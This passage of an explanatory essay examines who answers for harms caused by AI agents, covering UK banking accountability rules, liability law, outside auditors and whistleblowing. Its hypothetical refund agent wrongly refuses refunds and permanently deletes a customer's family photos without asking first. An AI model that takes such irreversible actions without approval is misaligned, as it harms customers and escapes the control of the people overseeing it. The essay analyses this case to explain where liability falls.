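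If the marketplace were a bank, one executive's statement of responsibilities would cover the refund agent, and she could no longer say she had assumed another department was checking it. The regime is therefore aimed at diffusion of responsibility. It does less to reduce moral distance, because she could take reasonable steps without ever reading a customer's complaint.

In a survey by the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), 94% of 117 senior managers and 96% of 119 firms said the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR) had meaningfully changed behaviour for the better. But the PRA was asking firms it supervises about its own rules, and it advised caution about the results. Reid notes in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample covered less than a tenth of the 1,500 institutions concerned.

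Independent evidence supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. In surveys by the Banking Standards Board, the share of employees who believed that their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. The trade association UK Finance surveyed 60 senior managers and found that banks had become more cautious about risk, according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*. UK Finance found less evidence of change among other staff, a group that would include most engineers in an AI company.

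For *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, Hickman and Brener (2024) interviewed senior people in the industry. Some interviewees said managers made decisions more conscientiously and kept clearer records of how they made them. Others described managers who "lawyer up" and avoid risks to protect themselves. This is close to what one would expect from Lerner and Tetlock's review, since managers who keep records from the start are preparing to explain their reasoning, while those who call a lawyer afterwards are defending a position.

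Penalties have been rare. Firms must tell the regulator when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such notifications about senior managers, a number it called "modest". The regime covered some 7,850 senior posts, so this was roughly one notification a year for every 2,200 posts. Either senior managers were behaving very well or firms were reluctant to report them. Hickman and Brener's interviewees disagreed about whether the lack of enforcement meant that the regime had failed.

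The regime has made it easier to assign responsibility, and about 70% of the PRA's own supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account. The evidence that it changed senior managers' conduct is weaker because it comes mostly from what they reported about themselves and their industry. Nobody can say how much harm the regime prevented, since all banks came under it at once, leaving no comparison group. The government and regulators now want to halve the regime's administrative burden, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026).

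AI agents also make the regime's central test harder to apply. The Mills Review, published in July 2026, examined the long-term effects of AI on retail finance for the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's other main financial regulator. No respondent wanted to change the accountability model, according to Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), and the Review found it robust where AI has relatively little autonomy. But CMS's *The Mills Review* describes an open question about what "reasonable steps" requires of a senior manager as AI becomes more autonomous. For example, if the refund agent can write instructions for its subagents, testing it once before launch might be enough, or a stricter regulator might expect the executive to sample its decisions every month.

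### A human name for every decision

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) published similar advice for companies in general. According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), they asked a panel of AI experts whether governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail. Of the 29 who responded, 72% agreed or strongly agreed that it will, 17% disagreed and 10% were neutral. The two organizations advised companies to "name a human accountable for every decision", because regulators, courts and boards will want somebody to hold responsible.

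The vote collected the panelists' opinions but did not test the advice, and it was not unanimous. Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed that treating agents as autonomous necessarily makes governance fail. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management thought treating them as autonomous might be fine for lower-stakes decisions.

Some evidence supports the majority's worry about how companies describe agents. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), in *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, studied more than 1,200 managers. When the AI was presented as an employee, the managers identified 18% fewer errors. They also assigned 9 percentage points less of the accountability for errors to individuals and 8 points more to the AI. Hou and colleagues, by contrast, found that human-like language had little or no effect on whom readers held responsible. A job title may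 matter more than a few words in an article, because managers already have habits for dealing with employees, such as not rechecking all their work. Kropp and colleagues work for BCG's research institute, so their study is not fully independent of the panel's organisers.

Their result is a reason not to treat the agent as responsible, but it does not show which person should be named instead. SmarterArticles objects that the person named may be the nearest employee, who approved a system she did not design and had little power to stop. A company that named her would be deliberately creating a moral crumple zone.

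In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who regularly used AI or rule-based systems in their jobs. The six doctors kept the final decision and answered for it, but the five bank employees had to explain loan decisions that software had made. "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer", one of them said. A loan officer recalled that the system approved one of two friends in very similar situations and denied the other, and that he could only apologize.

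Two branch managers also knew of customers who had gone bankrupt because of a medical emergency or a natural disaster. They thought the system had missed something important, but they had few ways to give it that feedback. Lee and colleagues call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers remain accountable for outcomes after some or all of the authority over those outcomes has moved to the AI.

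In the remaining workplaces, following the system's recommendation was the norm. A recruiting director said that anyone who disagreed with it had to justify themselves to the team, while anyone who accepted it usually did not. When people know which answer is expected of them, accountability leads them to conform, according to Lerner and Tetlock's review. Asking the marketplace's overseer to explain only the refusals she overturns would have the same effect. It would be better to also ask her to explain a random sample of the refusals she lets stand.

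The interviews give reason for caution about naming people as accountable for software, but they do not test the practice, because nobody had formally named these workers. The bank employees owed customers an explanation, but the customers could not penalise them for an error.

The regime for British bankers partly avoids this problem by starting with senior people, who have budgets and can change suppliers. A company deploying agents could do the same and name different people for different choices. At the marketplace, an executive would answer for the refund policy and for using an agent at all, and the operator would answer for the rule on missing records. The overseer would answer only for the cases she reviewed. The company could check each name by asking whether that person could stop the agent the same day without anyone else's permission.

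Evidence so far shows, at most, that naming a human helps assign blame. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people already give an employee a larger share of the responsibility when her teammate is an AI, and a name on a form would make her easier to find. No one has yet tested whether the named person then supervises the agent more carefully.

### Who pays for an agent's mistake

A company can be legally liable even when no one has identified a guilty employee. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that supply AI systems and organisations that use them. The strictest duties apply to uses that the Act classes as high-risk, which include hiring and credit scoring but not handling refunds. Authorities can fine companies that break the rules, but the fines do not compensate victims.

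Victims can seek compensation under the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but does not have to show that anyone was careless. If the technology makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the victim has shown that it is likely.

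None of this would help the 1,000 customers who don't get their refunds, because the directive covers death, injury, damaged property and the loss of private data, but not a loss of money alone. Those customers would need to claim under contract or consumer law, normally against the shop, and few people go to court over a small refund.

To see whether the directive could apply to the model developer, suppose the marketplace also sells photo books. When the agent refuses a refund, it closes the order and deletes the pictures the customer uploaded. Because a courier's record is late, the agent wrongly refuses a woman's request, and she loses the only copies of her family photographs.

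| Party | Could she claim from it under the directive? | Its best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the finished agent | Yes, if the agent was defective | Deleting the pictures was what the marketplace had asked for |
| Model developer | Yes, if the model was itself defective and made the agent defective | The fault lay in how the maker designed the agent |
| Company that wrote the courier plugin | Yes, on the same terms as the model developer | The maker's instructions called for an empty field |
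| Volunteer who gave away the framework | No, if the framework was free, open-source and outside any commercial activity | None needed |
| Marketplace, if it bought the agent ready-made | Usually not, though contract or negligence law may apply | It used the agent as the maker intended |

The law covers the model developer, but the developer would probably not be held liable in this case. A general-purpose model has no information about what an empty field means in a particular plugin unless someone provides it. The agent's maker, by contrast, let the agent delete files permanently without approval. The woman would have a stronger claim against the developer if the model had failed to follow a clear instruction to ask first.

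The victim needs to win against only one liable company, because each is liable for the full amount. That company can then try to recover a share from the others. The directive also prevents companies from using their terms of service to escape liability to the victim, which weakens the barrier to accountability that Nissenbaum called "ownership without liability."

The United States has no equivalent federal statute, so victims mostly rely on state law about negligence, defective products and contracts. Since January 2026, California law AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that someone else was at fault.

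American courts have considered whether a company that supplies technology for an AI product can be liable for harm the product causes, but an important case settled before trial, leaving the question unresolved. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let the case proceed, including the claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026. The ruling shows only that a claim against a technology supplier can survive an early challenge, and it concerned a chatbot rather than an agent that acts through tools.

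*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that the law does not hold people responsible for everything their human agents or machines do. Responsibility often depends on what they could have foreseen and which precautions they took, so the less predictable an AI agent is, the stronger their defence that they could not have foreseen the harm. Holding people liable without proof of carelessness avoids part of this problem, but only for the kinds of damage that the law covers.

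Paying victims may not make builders more careful, and it can make others less careful. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) studied an American law that ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft once they were 18 years old. Accidents became less likely after an aircraft passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer sue the manufacturer. Deployers might likewise test an agent less thoroughly if they expected the model developer to pay. The comparison fits the refused customers less well, because they can do nothing to make the agent safer.

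Liability has changed conduct in other industries, though not always the conduct of the company it targets. For AI agents, the evidence so far concerns who might have to pay for harm, and there is no good evidence yet that this threat has changed how anyone builds them.

### Outside auditors

An auditor can look for faults before anyone sues. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, according to Arnold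 & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

The commitments are voluntary, so consequences for a bad audit would have to come from customers, investors or some other law. The timetable is also awkward because the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards exist. Neither deadline has passed, so no one has yet shown that the accord changes conduct or assigns blame.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how companies hire auditors could matter a great deal. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random,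 paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Auditors in this group reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

This is some of the strongest evidence that an accountability rule can change what a company does to strangers, because the researchers measured pollution instead of asking managers about their attitudes. But the factories also faced a numerical legal limit and a regulator who could punish them. Before anyone could audit the refund agent, somebody would have to decide how many wrong refusals are too many. The accord's signatories are also hiring their own auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

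### Resignation, dismissal and whistleblowing

Auditors and courts often depend on employees to tell them where to look. Some AI researchers have recently acted on their concerns in public. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81*, described a surge in public attention to the danger. Coxon needed nobody's permission to resign, but gave up any influence inside the company, and a colleague or new recruit could take over the work.

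The dismissals at OpenAI are harder to interpret because the two sides disagree about the reason. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found that they had broken policies on handling sensitive information. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI maintains that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

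Parts of both accounts could be true, since someone can share information to make a product safer and still break a confidentiality rule. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have treated the same conduct as severely if it hadn't concerned safety. On either account, the company decided what its employees could tell an outside evaluator and could dismiss them over what they shared. The three researchers also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

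These cases fit the view, common among interviewed engineers, that builders can care and still lack power. But the sample is skewed, because employees who persuade a manager to delay a launch seldom make the news. The researchers also worked on the safety of very powerful AI, so their concern is weak evidence of how other engineers feel about customers who lose small sums.

Legal protection could make speaking up less risky. SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees who report catastrophic dangers. It protects only staff who assess or manage the most serious safety risks, and only when they report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with authority over the problem. It does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR. The danger must also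 be extreme, such as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. This law would not protect the plugin author if she reported 1,000 wrong refusals, though other employment laws might.

SB 53 is too new for anyone to know whether more employees speak up because of it. Evidence from corporate fraud suggests that financial rewards can encourage them to. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Other differences between healthcare and those industries may explain part of the gap. Of the employees who exposed fraud and gave their names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change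 significantly. A similar reward would do little for the plugin author, because her fault costs customers money and leaves the government nothing to recover.
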